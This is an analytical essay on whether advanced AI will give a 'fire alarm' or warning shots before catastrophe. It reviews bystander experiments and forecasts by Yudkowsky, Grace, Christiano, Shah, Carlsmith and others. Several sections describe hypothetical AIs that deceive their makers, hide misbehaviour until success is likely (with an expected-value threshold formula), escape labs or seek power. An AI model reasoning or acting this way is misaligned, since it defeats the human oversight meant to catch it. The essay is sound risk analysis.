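Yudkowsky relied on a famous experiment for his claim that company makes people hesitate. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had people fill in questionnaires while white smoke came into the room through a vent. 75% of those who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

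The most telling results came from eight groups of three real participants. If each person had behaved as the lone participants did, more than 98% of the groups would have produced at least one report (1 − 0.25³), but only three of the eight did. Of the 24 people, one reported the smoke within the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

Eight groups is a small sample, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Even if only half of people would report the smoke when alone, and being in a group made no difference, the chance that three or fewer of the eight groups would report it would be about one in 800.

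Yudkowsky called the cause pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group privately worries that something is wrong but assumes from the others' calm that they aren't worried. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees a calm group. This account combines two explanations, which can each hold without the other and call for different remedies.

A woman in the smoky room might think there is probably a fire but hate to be the only one to leave. More evidence of a fire may not be enough to make her go, because she needs to know that the others won't think her a coward. An alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would assure her of that.

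Suppose instead that she stays because her two neighbours' calm has convinced her that the smoke is harmless, not because she is embarrassed. At first she thought a fire was 50% likely. She assumes that a person using their own judgement would sit still through a real fire 25% of the time and through harmless steam 90% of the time, so seeing two calm neighbours lowers her estimate to about 7%. That is correct only if the neighbours made up their minds independently. If they are calm because they have been looking at *her*, their calm is almost no evidence and her estimate should stay near 50%. Somebody could get her to leave by pointing this out, or by telling her privately that the building is on fire, without creating any common knowledge.

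The participants' own accounts favour this second explanation. Those who hadn't reported the smoke all said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two, from different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and didn't seem bothered by this. Latané and Darley therefore put more weight on how people interpreted the smoke than on a wish to hide fear. But these accounts are weak evidence, because nearly all the participants also claimed to have paid little or no attention to the others in the room, which the results make hard to believe. The wish to hide fear could also have affected how they interpreted the smoke, since a person who doesn't want to look scared has a motive to decide that it is steam.

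Another experiment by the same two psychologists fits neither explanation. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), people overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure, believing that nobody else, one other person or four others could hear it. Those who thought they were alone were much more likely to help, and on average reacted more than three times as fast as those who thought others were listening. Nobody could see anyone else, so people had no audience to be embarrassed in front of and no calm faces to read. Darley and Latané concluded that each person felt less responsible because others might help.

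The same thing could have happened with the smoke, since one report would have been enough for everybody. Yudkowsky's earlier post on the smoke experiment, *Bystander Apathy*, lists diffusion of responsibility first of the two main causes, but the 2017 essay leaves it out. The omission matters because an alarm does little for people who each hope somebody else will deal with the problem. As the volunteer's dilemma in the previous section showed, the alarm may even make them less likely to act.

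### What happens when there is an alarm

Yudkowsky wrote that he had read several replications and variations of the smoke experiment and that the effect was "blatant". However, in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) found plenty of research on whether bystanders help a victim but remarkably few controlled experiments on whether they leave a building. Their experiment is useful here because it used a fire alarm instead of smoke.

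They tested 150 people at Brown University, half in a real room and half in a virtual copy of it. Each participant was matching pictures on a screen when the alarm went off. Some were alone, some stood next to an actor who glanced at the alarm and went back to the task, and some stood next to an actor who walked out. In the virtual room, the actor was an animated figure. Across both rooms, 26 of 50 people left when they were alone, 9 of 50 left when their companion ignored the alarm, and 38 of 50 left when their companion walked out.

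The passive companion had a weaker effect in the virtual room, where most people assumed the alarm was part of the experiment, compared with only 20% in the real room. The table compares the real room's figures, which follow from the paper's totals and regression results, with those for smoke.

| Company | Reported the smoke (1968) | Walked out at the alarm (2016, real room) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% | 68% (17 of 25) |
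| Actors who took no notice | 10% (two actors) | 12% (3 of 25, one actor) |
| Two other real participants | 38% of groups (3 of 8) | Not tested |
| An actor who left | Not tested | 92% (23 of 25) |

If an alarm makes it socially safe to leave, a calm companion should have much less influence when an alarm is ringing than when there is only smoke. His influence seems to have been about the same in both cases. The alarm was also clearly public, with two people standing side by side under a siren and flashing lights.

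Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the actor undermined the alarm by looking straight at it and carrying on, which showed the participant that at least one person didn't think leaving was the obvious thing to do. Two strangers who weren't acting might have looked at each other and left. But if so, the alarm works only when people already agree on what it means, and the sound doesn't create that agreement.

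The experiment also gives a little support to the idea that people stay for social reasons rather than because they feel safe. Participants afterwards rated how much risk they had felt, from 0 to 100. If a calm companion had reassured them, participants with a companion should have felt less at risk than those without, and people who felt less at risk should have been more likely to stay. Kinateder and Warren found neither pattern reliably, although the difference between the groups was close to statistically significant and people may not remember such feelings well.

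### Grace's account of how alarms work

Katja Grace (2021), the lead author of the survey that Yudkowsky had cited, published a long reply on the AI Impacts website. She strongly agreed with about half of his essay and tentatively accepted that people are less cautious when they fear seeming afraid. But she doubted that alarms fix this, or that people escape most dangers, including fires, through anything like the kind of alarm he described.

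Grace's first objection was that people often ignore alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm also ringing, participants who sat with actors stayed in the room anyway. Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, told her the experiment was genuine but his team never wrote it up. He recalled that they had also tried three real participants together, and that people were always slower when they weren't alone. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left as soon as a person in a vest told them to. She also collected roughly a month of tweets about people ignoring alarms in an airport, in a hospital, and in a meeting with representatives of the town fire marshal.

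She also mentioned a much worse case, a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people. All ten were in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

Much of this is anecdote. People rarely tweet about alarms that everyone obeyed, and Grace allowed that the Woolworths alarm may have come too late. Only Abrams's recollection compares honest strangers who heard an alarm together with people who heard one alone. One reader of Grace's reply guessed that such a group would reliably do the right thing. Another reader responded by citing the results for the eight groups of three, but those groups saw smoke and heard no alarm. The published experiment at Brown is better, though limited, evidence for Grace's view.

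Her second objection was that it is hard to say what an alarm makes common knowledge. It can't be that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one. (She had seen a suggestion that alarms which call the fire brigade automatically are right at least 15% of the time.) It could be some small chance of fire, but people have no idea what chance an alarm indicates. The best candidate she found was that the risk is high enough for people to leave. Yet if an alarm went off in her own house and there was no smoke, she would expect to look silly to her housemates for standing outside and calling the fire brigade.

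She also argued that if alarms sometimes fail to make leaving acceptable, they can hardly ever create common knowledge that it is acceptable, since a person who hears one can't be sure it isn't one of the failures. This is true of strict common knowledge, but almost nothing public meets that standard. People can act together on the looser standard of common *p*-belief, under which an alarm that everyone understands 95% of the time is good enough. Evidence that alarms fail often, as they did in the experiment with the passive actor, does damage Yudkowsky's account.

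Grace guessed that fire alarms save lives mostly by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, especially people who are asleep, rather than by creating common knowledge. When she looked up stories of alarms that had saved someone's life, they were about people waking in the night or learning of a fire elsewhere in the building. None was about friends who had noticed smoke but were too polite to react until an alarm sounded, though she admitted that few people would want to tell that story. She recalled from fire statistics, without much confidence, that most people who die in fires are awake.

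Alarms can also work through authority. In schools and student halls, people leave because someone in charge requires it and will make trouble for them if they don't. Officials wrote that rule long before any fire, so writing it didn't make them look frightened. The noise also gives people a reason to go outside that has nothing to do with courage. Grace fled one Oxford student hall so often that she stopped worrying about fire, but she still remembered the horror of the sound.

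Other excuses would do equally well. If a man's frail mother insists on going out at the first whiff of smoke, he can leave with her as a dutiful son. Grace similarly suggested that the host of a crowded party during the COVID-19 pandemic should put the drinks outside, so that nervous guests could go out on the pretext of getting one.

An alarm also gives a cautious person something to point to. Her friends may doubt that she smells smoke, but they can hear the siren themselves. This is the closest of these mechanisms to Yudkowsky's. It doesn't require common knowledge or a single dramatic moment, because each piece of evidence makes it slightly less awkward to speak up. Grace thought that in 2021 someone worried about AI sounded more reasonable if they could mention the language model GPT-3 or a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad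 as extinction. A reader objected that putting the risk at 5% isn't the same as agreeing that it is serious.

She was less sure about embarrassment itself. The smoke in the experiment was harmless, so the groups that stayed were technically right, and perhaps people on their own are too jumpy. But reporting smoke takes so little effort that the groups' inaction is hard to defend. She also doubted that fear has much to do with it. She thought walking out of a silent room because of smoke would be about as hard as walking out because banknotes were falling past the window, wearing a cape in public, or being the first to dance. People dislike standing out, and looking frightened is only one way to stand out. If she is right, a signal that it is acceptable to be afraid would remove only part of the difficulty.

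### Concern without an alarm

Grace describes an ordinary escape from a fire as starting when somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and wonders if it might be smoke. A third gets up to look, and a fourth remembers the dry grass in the next room. Each remark makes it easier for the next person to sound slightly more worried. Worry can also fail to build. Grace was once standing in a foreign square with colleagues when they heard a tremendous bang. They joked about bombs, responded to the jokes only with more jokes, and moved on to other topics while she quietly looked for news on her phone.

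Grace thought that concern about technological risks had grown in much the same way. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence for the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, and several national bans followed. That report came closest to being an alarm, but it existed because a smaller number of people were already worried and investigating. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, began with a few scientists who were uneasy about certain experiments. It grew and led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, though other scientists opposed those who were worried to the end. Grace knew of no single moment in either case when worry became respectable for everyone. She said she was working from a quick reading of the history, so the two cases show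 that caution can grow without an alarm but not how often it does.

A commenter on her essay thought that all this missed the point. Natural alarms may well be missing for most risks, they argued, and that may be exactly the problem, because without them people have no way to create common knowledge. Such a mechanism takes money and effort to set up, so we shouldn't expect one to exist where nobody has made that investment. The commenter cited the international response to COVID-19, the *Challenger* disaster, Chernobyl and climate change as evidence that people don't coordinate well in advance.

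The commenter's logic is sound, because alarms can be rare, as Grace showed, and still be important. The commenter's examples are weaker, because they show that people failed but not that a lack of common knowledge was the cause. Reactor operators can badly misjudge a reactor without any of them waiting for permission to worry. Grace's cases are also mostly successes and the commenter's are all failures, so we can't learn much from either list about how often gradual concern arrives in time.

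A small example shows how they could both be right. Ten people in an office smell smoke. One will leave at once, the next will leave after seeing one person go, the next after seeing two, and so on up to the last, who will leave only after the other nine. The whole office empties, one person at a time, without an alarm. But if the second person is slightly more timid and waits for two people to leave, one person walks out, nobody follows, and nine stay in the smoke, although the office as a whole is almost as worried as before. Sociologists call this a threshold model. A siren that made everyone expect the others to leave would get the nine out, but so would one more person willing to go second.

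The experiment at Brown suggests that such people have a large effect, since nearly everyone in the real room left when a companion did. It also shows that gradual concern depends on people seeing one another leave, even though the people in the office don't need common knowledge. If ten people smelled the same smoke in ten closed rooms, one person's leaving would not encourage the others to leave.

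Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, summarised Grace's reply for the Alignment Newsletter and called it really thorough. He saw much of his own work as the gradual effort to increase caution that she recommended, although he thought of it as producing better evidence and fitting arguments to particular audiences. He added that he might now look for ways to reduce the shame of seeming afraid. He didn't say whether he thought she was right about alarms in buildings, and he slightly misreported her view of them. He wrote that she denied that alarms work by providing evidence of a fire, but her best guess was that they mostly help people who don't yet know there is one.

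### Which claims survive

Yudkowsky's best-supported claim is that signs of AGI will remain open to dispute. It rests on how little we can tell from a milestone about the distance still to go, so it would stand even if he were wrong about how fire alarms work. But his reasons don't justify saying "never". The examples of the Wright brothers and Fermi show that experts can miss what is coming, but not that they always will, and he admitted that some future surprise might change matters.

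That claim also doesn't fully support his conclusion. By his own account, a fire alarm is *weak* evidence of fire, and people can leave the building while still arguing about whether there is one. A sign of AGI could therefore serve as an alarm even if people disputed it, provided they had agreed beforehand that it counted and what to do when it appeared. Yudkowsky did say that nobody had proposed a convincing alarm, and that the next person to propose one would choose something different. But people could still come to an agreement, which is roughly what Grace meant when she pointed out that fire alarms don't occur in nature and somebody has to build them. She thought Stephen Hawking's announcement that AI was a problem had been more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because he took responsibility for the judgement so that others didn't have to.

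His account of how alarms work in buildings is weaker. People clearly act more slowly when others are present, but fear of embarrassment, misplaced trust in other people's calm and the hope that someone else will deal with the problem probably all contribute. Of these, only embarrassment clearly calls for the kind of alarm he describes. Real alarms serve several purposes. Creating common knowledge may be one of them, particularly where people have practised leaving together, but he gave no good evidence that it is the main one.

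People could still act in time without an alarm, because worry can spread from person to person. Grace advised people to read the evidence as it comes in and correct for their own wish to look calm, rather than jump into action because no alarm will ever ring. But worry takes time to spread, and there may not be enough of it with AI. In a footnote, Grace wrote that she was more worried about AI than most people and suspected that it would be too late by the time everyone was ready to act together.

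## Which of the two did writers who expected continuous takeoff predict?

Of the writers who expected continuous takeoff, or at least took it seriously, nearly all who explained what warnings they had in mind described warning shots. The closest any of them came to predicting a fire alarm was a 2025 comment that said there might be one. Grace feared that people would not become worried about AI quickly enough, and some people have found continuous takeoff reassuring because worry has longer to spread if AI becomes powerful gradually. After Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* in 2018, one reader remarked that talk of a slow takeoff usually came with a vague sense that the usual institutions would handle it, though Christiano had not claimed that.

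Someone who predicts that the world will be warned could mean at least four things. The weakest claim is that evidence will exist, like the traces that let an engineer catch the escaped agent in the first section. A stronger claim is that there will be visible harm, as there would have been if the agent had emptied customers' bank accounts. A third is that concern will spread, so that most of the ten laboratory heads are frightened, whether or not they know that the others are. The strongest claim, and the only one that predicts a fire alarm, is that it will become common knowledge that action is due, as it did when all ten raised their hands.

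### What Christiano expected

Christiano's 2018 essay mainly argues that progress towards AGI would be gradual, and says little about warnings. But he thought that on such a path "it will become quite obvious that AI is going to transform the world" well before AI could kill everybody. He added that everyone would probably already be "freaking out". Policymakers would have time to respond, and researchers could try out different approaches to safety. He didn't expect this to be enough, because it would all happen within a few years and people "could easily drop the ball" if they hadn't prepared.

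If everyone is freaking out, concern about AI has spread. But Christiano thought AI's power would be obvious, and people can see that power and be terrified of losing their jobs to it without thinking about extinction.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, and the two men then argued about it in writing. Yudkowsky doubted that people would freak out in any useful way. He said that COVID-19 had also arrived in fairly smooth and predictable waves, and governments had still not rushed to build more vaccine factories. He suggested that shortly before the end many people might nervously wonder in private whether he had been right, but since nobody could say so aloud, each would conclude that they must be wrong. This is pluralistic ignorance again, which gradual progress doesn't prevent by itself.

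Christiano replied that by things getting crazy he had meant, for example, Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip manufacturers expanding so fast that they drove up the price of their inputs, and valuations of AI companies soaring. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late to help. Everyone could see such a boom, but it would mainly show that investors expect AI to be valuable, and people wouldn't necessarily learn from it whether others were afraid.

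Christiano discusses warnings most fully in *What failure looks like* (2019), the article to which AISafety.info traces the term "warning shot". It tells two stories. In the first, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure. Automated law enforcement, for example, lowers the number of complaints by suppressing them. People do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree about whether things are going well. Any state that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano thought there might never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes" that something has gone wrong, which comes close to predicting that there will be no fire alarm.

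In the second story, some AI systems end up seeking influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that is the best way to get it. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company might disappear with its customers' money. Christiano expected people to understand this danger in general terms, but thought the overall risk would be hard to estimate and might be expensive to reduce. Society might therefore do nothing until it had a clear warning shot. But he added that if people are good at catching failures while they are still small, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all."

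If an automated payments system sends $1,000 to the wrong account, engineers might correct it the same day, before it can misdirect $10 million. Such corrections are sensible, but they also prevent the larger failures that would have alarmed outsiders. They do nothing about a system that behaves well only while people can correct it. In Christiano's story, such systems all change their behaviour at about the same time, probably during a war or some other crisis, when it is too late to recover. He argued that the diligence that makes AI safer from day to day could also make it look safer than it is, though he didn't predict that engineers would be this good at catching small failures.

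By 2021 Christiano had also made a plainer forecast of visible harm, which McCluskey quoted that year. He expected AI employees to embezzle funds, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert. Such cases would be rare, but there would be "periodic high-profile blow-ups". He also expected concern to spread, but thought people might not reach a consensus.

### Forecasts of accidents

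Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who summarised Grace's reply, gave one of the most concrete descriptions of a useful early accident. In 2020 comments, he said that a lot depended, for him, on takeoff being slow. When he tried to imagine a fast takeoff, he put the chance of doom at roughly 80%. A sceptical reader asked him what sort of warning shot he had in mind.

Shah imagined a company that adapts a language model to take orders and payments in restaurants. A customer mentions that he has just broken up with his partner of ten years, and the AI gives him a free meal. The company expects the system to adapt once people exploit this, but two days later people are still getting free meals and the losses have reached millions of dollars. Human cashiers take over. After a few months, engineers discover that the AI had learned to value tips a hundred times as much as other money, because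 in training it could influence the tip but not the price. Customers who got free food felt guilty and tipped generously, so the AI kept giving food away. Safety researchers draw the general lesson that a system can remain competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. The example spreads quickly among the public, or at least among safety researchers at the ten leading AI companies.

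The restaurant accident causes visible harm and spreads concern, but it wouldn't have to become common knowledge to be useful. A company whose cashier gives away food has good reason to fix the problem whatever its rivals do, like Carla moving her models off rented servers in the earlier game. If most important problems are like this, private evidence may be all that companies need, and Shah could be right to be hopeful even without a fire alarm. The same accident would be much less useful if the remedy were a joint pause.

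The sceptical reader objected that AIs might be either clever enough to hide their treachery or too stupid to be treacherous, and that progress might pass quickly through the range in between. Companies might also settle for a cheap fix, or decide that the AI had failed because it wasn't clever enough and build a cleverer one. Shah had already outlined his answer to anyone who said that such an accident was no warning about some worse danger. He would say that the worse danger was unlikely, or that it would appear before AI became superintelligent, or that a milder version would appear first and researchers would see where it led. That last answer depends on researchers recognising the milder version as an early form of the worse danger.

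The reader then asked how Shah would respond if MIRI claimed that a new system had a dangerous flaw of a kind nobody had yet seen. Would he conclude that MIRI was wrong, because he expected a warning shot before any serious failure? Shah said yes, as a starting point, although he would also consider MIRI's arguments. He thought it quite likely that a company would one day reason the same way when deciding whether to release a powerful system. He would probably make similar arguments himself, but only to show that the system wouldn't cause a catastrophe, not that it wasn't deceptive.

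The absence of warning shots can become evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how likely we assume a real danger is to produce them. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 20% chance that her new system is dangerous, and that if it isn't, there is a 90% chance that she will have seen no alarming failures in weaker systems. If she also thinks a real danger would come without such failures only 10% of the time, seeing none lowers her estimate to about 3%. If she thinks that would happen 80% of the time, her estimate falls only to about 18%. People who are too confident that they will get a warning shot may therefore be less cautious than people who never expected one.

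Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, also predicted accidents but was much gloomier about what would follow. In 2021 he wrote that even with a slow takeoff there would probably be a series of increasingly bad accidents, ending in an irreversible catastrophe that people couldn't coordinate to prevent. He first spread the accidents over "a decade or two", but changed this to "some number of years" after a reader objected that even Christiano expected only about a decade. Byrnes said he hadn't thought much about takeoff speeds, but his point was that even twenty years might not be enough.

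The same reader doubted that there would be many accidents. The reader expected people to treat the early ones like self-driving car crashes, and later AIs to be clever enough to wait until they could succeed. Another reader imagined an AI that escapes from a laboratory unnoticed and gains power on the internet for several years. If anyone did notice, others would call it a publicity stunt and refuse to wipe their hard drives. Byrnes replied that an AI not yet far beyond human ability might need a supercomputer to run on, know only one way to break into one, and leave traces that security staff could follow. He didn't think the question mattered much, because researchers would have to do the same work in advance either way.

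In 2021, McCluskey estimated how likely different AI harms were to cause a fire alarm. He gave malicious software that rewrites itself a 10% chance of causing one about AI, and a 60% chance of causing major damage without the resulting alarm focusing on AI. If these are separate outcomes, only one in seven cases of major damage would lead to an alarm about AI. He thought people would mostly blame whoever wrote the software. He was more hopeful about Christiano's scenarios of AI employees embezzling and AI assistants making threats, which he gave a 30% chance of causing a fire alarm and a further 30% chance of getting plenty of publicity without a clear alarm. But he expected the spectacular cases to come too shortly before full human-level AI to give much warning.

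McCluskey used "fire alarm" to mean roughly something that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on AI alignment, did at the time. This definition measures how far concern has spread. It is closer to common knowledge than Kokotajlo's count of changed minds, because other people can hear researchers who sound worried. It doesn't cover whether anyone agrees about what to do.

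McCluskey admitted that his probabilities were guesses and wouldn't defend them. He also didn't commit to a view of takeoff, so he may not have expected a continuous one. But one of his scenarios, to which he gave 15%, is clearly gradual. In it, AI systems overtake people in one field after another, at a moderate pace that is hard to measure. He compared this to the early years of flight, when most authorities doubted reports that the Wright brothers had flown, and expected "massive confusion about whether to be alarmed".

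About three years later, another reader reviewed the list and found that several of the signs were close, including plans to spend $100 billion on a data centre and public warnings from eminent researchers. The reader thought it had been fairly random which signs got a response.

### Carlsmith's doubts

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021, does not assume either a sudden or a gradual takeoff. Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that try to gain power in ways their makers never intended. He thought people would plausibly see and correct this behaviour first in weaker systems, which are worse at predicting what will get them caught. He called these cases warning shots, including those that researchers deliberately provoke in a sealed test. A warning shot in this sense need not hurt anyone or become known outside the laboratory.

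Carlsmith quoted AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel as an example of the optimistic view. Garfinkel had argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and would then "presumably or hopefully" stop building systems that kept failing in the same horrible way. Carlsmith thought relying on this was overoptimistic.

His simplest reason was that people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If engineers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. He also expected warning shots to become rarer as systems became more capable, whether or not anyone had made them safer. More capable systems can better judge what people will notice and correct. The earlier failures would then seem to have been fixed, or to have been mistakes that newer systems were too intelligent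 to make.

Even widespread awareness of the risk might not keep organisations from using power-seeking AI agents. Carlsmith found it plausible that at some point practically every reasonably cautious organisation would know that existing AI agents were prone to seek power in some realistic circumstances. Others would use those agents anyway, for profit or advantage, which would put pressure on the cautious organisations to do the same.

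This part of his forecast goes well beyond private evidence, since it describes at least mutual knowledge among the cautious. It also shows a limit of fire alarms. An alarm could help Carla and Dev because each would postpone if sure that the other would. But if Dev preferred to race ahead even knowing that Carla had stopped, assurance about her wouldn't change his mind. Somebody would have to change his incentives, for example by law.

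Carlsmith compared AI risk to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. He pointed out that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which could make people respond faster. Still, the danger of climate change is common knowledge, and that has not been enough to stop it.

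### Human-level AI as a fire alarm

The best counterexample to the idea that these writers predicted only warning shots comes from an argument about a 2025 MIRI essay. The essay claimed that AI vastly outperforms people at a narrow task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A critic objected that getting from one to the other had often taken years. Someone more sympathetic conceded that the wording was hyperbolic. Go programs had taken about eight years to get from reasonable play to far beyond any human, and chess programs about forty.

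Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought that such a gap would matter a great deal. If AIs roughly as good as people at software engineering, AI research and every other job that can be done remotely existed for several years before far better AIs, he thought it would be "way more obvious that AI is a huge deal". He added that "human-level AI might be a fire alarm for ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Later in the discussion he described a world in which it was obvious to everyone, especially people working at AI companies, that human-level AI had arrived.

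Shlegeris used "fire alarm" much as Yudkowsky had, to mean a sign of what AI can do, with no accident involved. His prediction follows more directly from continuous progress than any forecast of accidents does. If slightly weaker systems come first and people put them to work, millions of people will see what those systems can do, and see that others have seen it too, without needing a report. That shared awareness could easily meet the looser standard of common *p*-belief, unlike awareness of an incident inside a laboratory.

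Shlegeris said only that human-level AI *might* be an alarm. Its arrival would make it obvious that AI is a huge deal, but people could all agree on that and still disagree about whether superintelligence would soon follow and whether it would be dangerous. They might also simply enjoy the cheap labour. For human-level AI to make action seem due, people would already need some understanding of what its arrival meant, like the understanding that made the famous researcher's resignation matter to Carla.

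His optimism also didn't depend mainly on the alarm. He thought a three-year window made an AI takeover about three times less likely, but he also expected people to use the time to study how AIs go wrong, and to have human-level AIs do safety research and help guard against more powerful ones. He didn't say how much of the improvement would come from alarm. He still put the overall chance of a takeover at about 35%.

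One of the essay's defenders replied by comparing the problem to raising a dragon in a city. However much experience the keepers have with the baby, they have none with a dragon that can defeat the army, and they have to handle that one correctly the first time. The defender questioned whether people could use a warning to solve the problem, but didn't deny that they would get one.

### From gradual progress to early failures

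Even if AI progresses continuously, an early failure will happen where people can see it only if at least four other things are true. Weaker systems must appear early enough, and people must give them enough to do. These systems must have a recognisable version of the flaw that makes stronger systems dangerous. They must act on that flaw while people can still notice. And the problem must not have been quietly fixed while it was small, as it is in Christiano's story.

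Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about timing. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly weaker system would come before the fatal one, but thought it might come only hours before. He said the first nuclear reactor also had a precursor that could almost sustain a chain reaction, and it was the same reactor an hour earlier. Christiano replied that if some system could improve itself explosively within a day, another system years earlier could have done so within a month. For warnings, the time between the two systems matters more than whether progress is continuous. Astral Codex Ten made this point with Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

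The "few months" in Shah's restaurant example show why. If the move from partial to full automation takes three years, as Davidson forecast, a four-month investigation would use up a ninth of that time. Shah deliberately set his example earlier, when the US economy might be growing at 4% a year. He thought later warnings could also help, since companies would by then have adapted to the faster pace.

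Timing isn't the only difficulty. An AI's abilities can improve smoothly while its behaviour changes all at once. Suppose an AI has goals that its makers don't want. Let *s* be its chance of getting away with acting on them, *G* what it gains if it succeeds and *L* what it loses if people catch it. Acting pays when *sG* is greater than (1 − *s*)*L*, which means when

*s* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If an AI would lose nine times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it will do nothing wrong until *s*, its chance of success, passes the threshold of 0.9. This holds even if its makers improve it in tiny steps that each raise *s* by a hundredth. When it does act, it has only about one chance in ten of failing and so giving a warning.

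Yudkowsky made the same argument in words. He thought an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait until it could hide everything, and then strike. Until then, its operators would probably be pleased with how well it behaved. Carlsmith similarly noted that the awareness that lets an AI see the benefits of power may be closely related to the awareness that lets it avoid getting caught. If so, the period of open misbehaviour could be short or absent, even when overall progress is gradual.

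The same calculation shows when early failures are likely. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that an AI might expect its makers to change its goals before it is strong enough to take over. Such an AI loses little by acting early. If *L* falls until it equals *G*, the threshold drops to 0.5, and an AI that acts as soon as it passes the threshold fails about half the time. The post also notes that AI abilities are jagged, meaning excellent in some areas and very weak in others, so an AI may overestimate itself. An AI that puts its chance of success at 0.95 when it is really 0.2 will act and probably fail.

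All this applies only to an AI that weighs the consequences of getting caught. The restaurant AI wasn't hiding anything, so the calculation would not have stopped it from giving away food. Continuous progress is therefore a better reason to expect damaging blunders than failed takeover attempts.

### From early failures to common knowledge

After an early failure, people must connect it with a larger danger. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* responds to people who say they will start to worry when a language model tries to deceive someone and fails. The post argues that such an attempt will, by definition, look "amateurish, incompetent, and perhaps even adorable". The model's weakness makes the failure survivable but also easy to laugh at. McCluskey's malicious software, by contrast, would do real damage, but people could blame a human for it.

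News of the event must also spread, and people must learn how others interpreted it. In Shah's example, the news might reach only safety researchers at ten companies. If they all draw the right lesson but their chief executives don't know what the other chief executives think, the companies still lack common knowledge of the danger.

Gradual progress could even make this harder, because it offers no obvious moment for people to react together. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, another EA Forum post, compares a fast takeoff to the first atomic bomb test and the particle collider at CERN, where people could argue about whether to cross a clear threshold. The author suggests that when capabilities grow slowly, researchers are more likely to take each small step without carefully evaluating the risk. The author called this a guess based on very few examples, though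 it fits McCluskey's expectation of massive confusion.

On the other hand, a gradual path gives people more than one chance to react. If each major incident had the one-in-seven chance of causing an alarm that McCluskey's figures imply, and the incidents were independent, five of them would give a 54% chance of at least one alarm. But they probably wouldn't be independent. When people see that nobody reacts to an incident, they learn that others are willing to carry on, as the participants at Brown learned from a passive companion. That makes them less likely to react to the next one. A series of warning shots could therefore make it common knowledge that nobody will act.

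Alternatively, each incident could persuade a few more people to speak up, as in Grace's account of an ordinary escape from a fire. Either outcome is possible under continuous progress, depending on whether people can see others responding and whether they have agreed on any action.

The table sorts the predictions by the strongest claim each writer made, though many hedged. It includes Kokotajlo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who debated warning shots with Shah in 2020.

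| Writer | Date | Claim | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, *Takeoff speeds* | 2018 | AI's power will be obvious, and probably everyone will be freaking out | Concern will spread |
| Christiano, *What failure looks like* | 2019 | People will generally understand the danger, but may get no medium-sized warning shots and reach no consensus | Concern will spread |
| Garfinkel | 2020 | People should notice a real problem well before it is catastrophic | Concern will spread |
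| Shah | 2020 | Costly accidents will teach AI companies about the risks in time | Concern will spread |
| Hubinger | 2020 | A warning shot is unlikely for an AI that behaves well in training only to deceive its makers | None, for this danger |
| Kokotajlo | 2020 | Evidence of danger will abound, but may not wake up people who ignore it | Evidence will exist |
| Christiano, quoted by McCluskey | By 2021 | There will be periodic high-profile blow-ups | Visible harm will occur |
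| Christiano, debating Yudkowsky | 2021 | Enormous investment and very fast growth will come before any catastrophe | Evidence will exist, of AI's power |
| Byrnes | 2021 | Accidents will get worse, and people will still fail to coordinate | Visible harm will occur |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Cautious organisations may all come to know of the danger, while others carry on | Concern will spread |
| McCluskey, on malicious software | 2021 | 60% chance of major damage without alarm about AI, 10% chance of a fire alarm | Visible harm will occur |
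| Shlegeris | 2025 | Human-level AI might be a fire alarm for superintelligence | Common knowledge, as a possibility |

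## Did people arguing about warning shots mean different things by the term?

Hubinger, Shah and Kokotajlo, who look far apart in the table above, argued about warning shots in 2020 in the comments on a post by Hubinger. They found that they had been using the term for at least three different things. Shah meant any persuasive evidence of danger, Hubinger meant harm done by an AI in use, and Kokotajlo meant something bad enough to wake up people who had ignored the evidence. Sorting this out settled part of their disagreement, but not the main part, which was about how deceptive AIs would behave.

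### Why similar AIs might give no warning

Hubinger, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, argued in his post that the first AGI systems would probably be very similar to one another. He reasoned that training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one would have enough to run many copies, and most other organisations would find it cheaper to rent a copy than to train their own. A state that refused to depend on a rival's AI would probably still copy the rival's method, because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers would then use the first system to help build the next ones, which would inherit its flaws. Hubinger thought this could happen in a slow, continuous takeoff involving many organisations.

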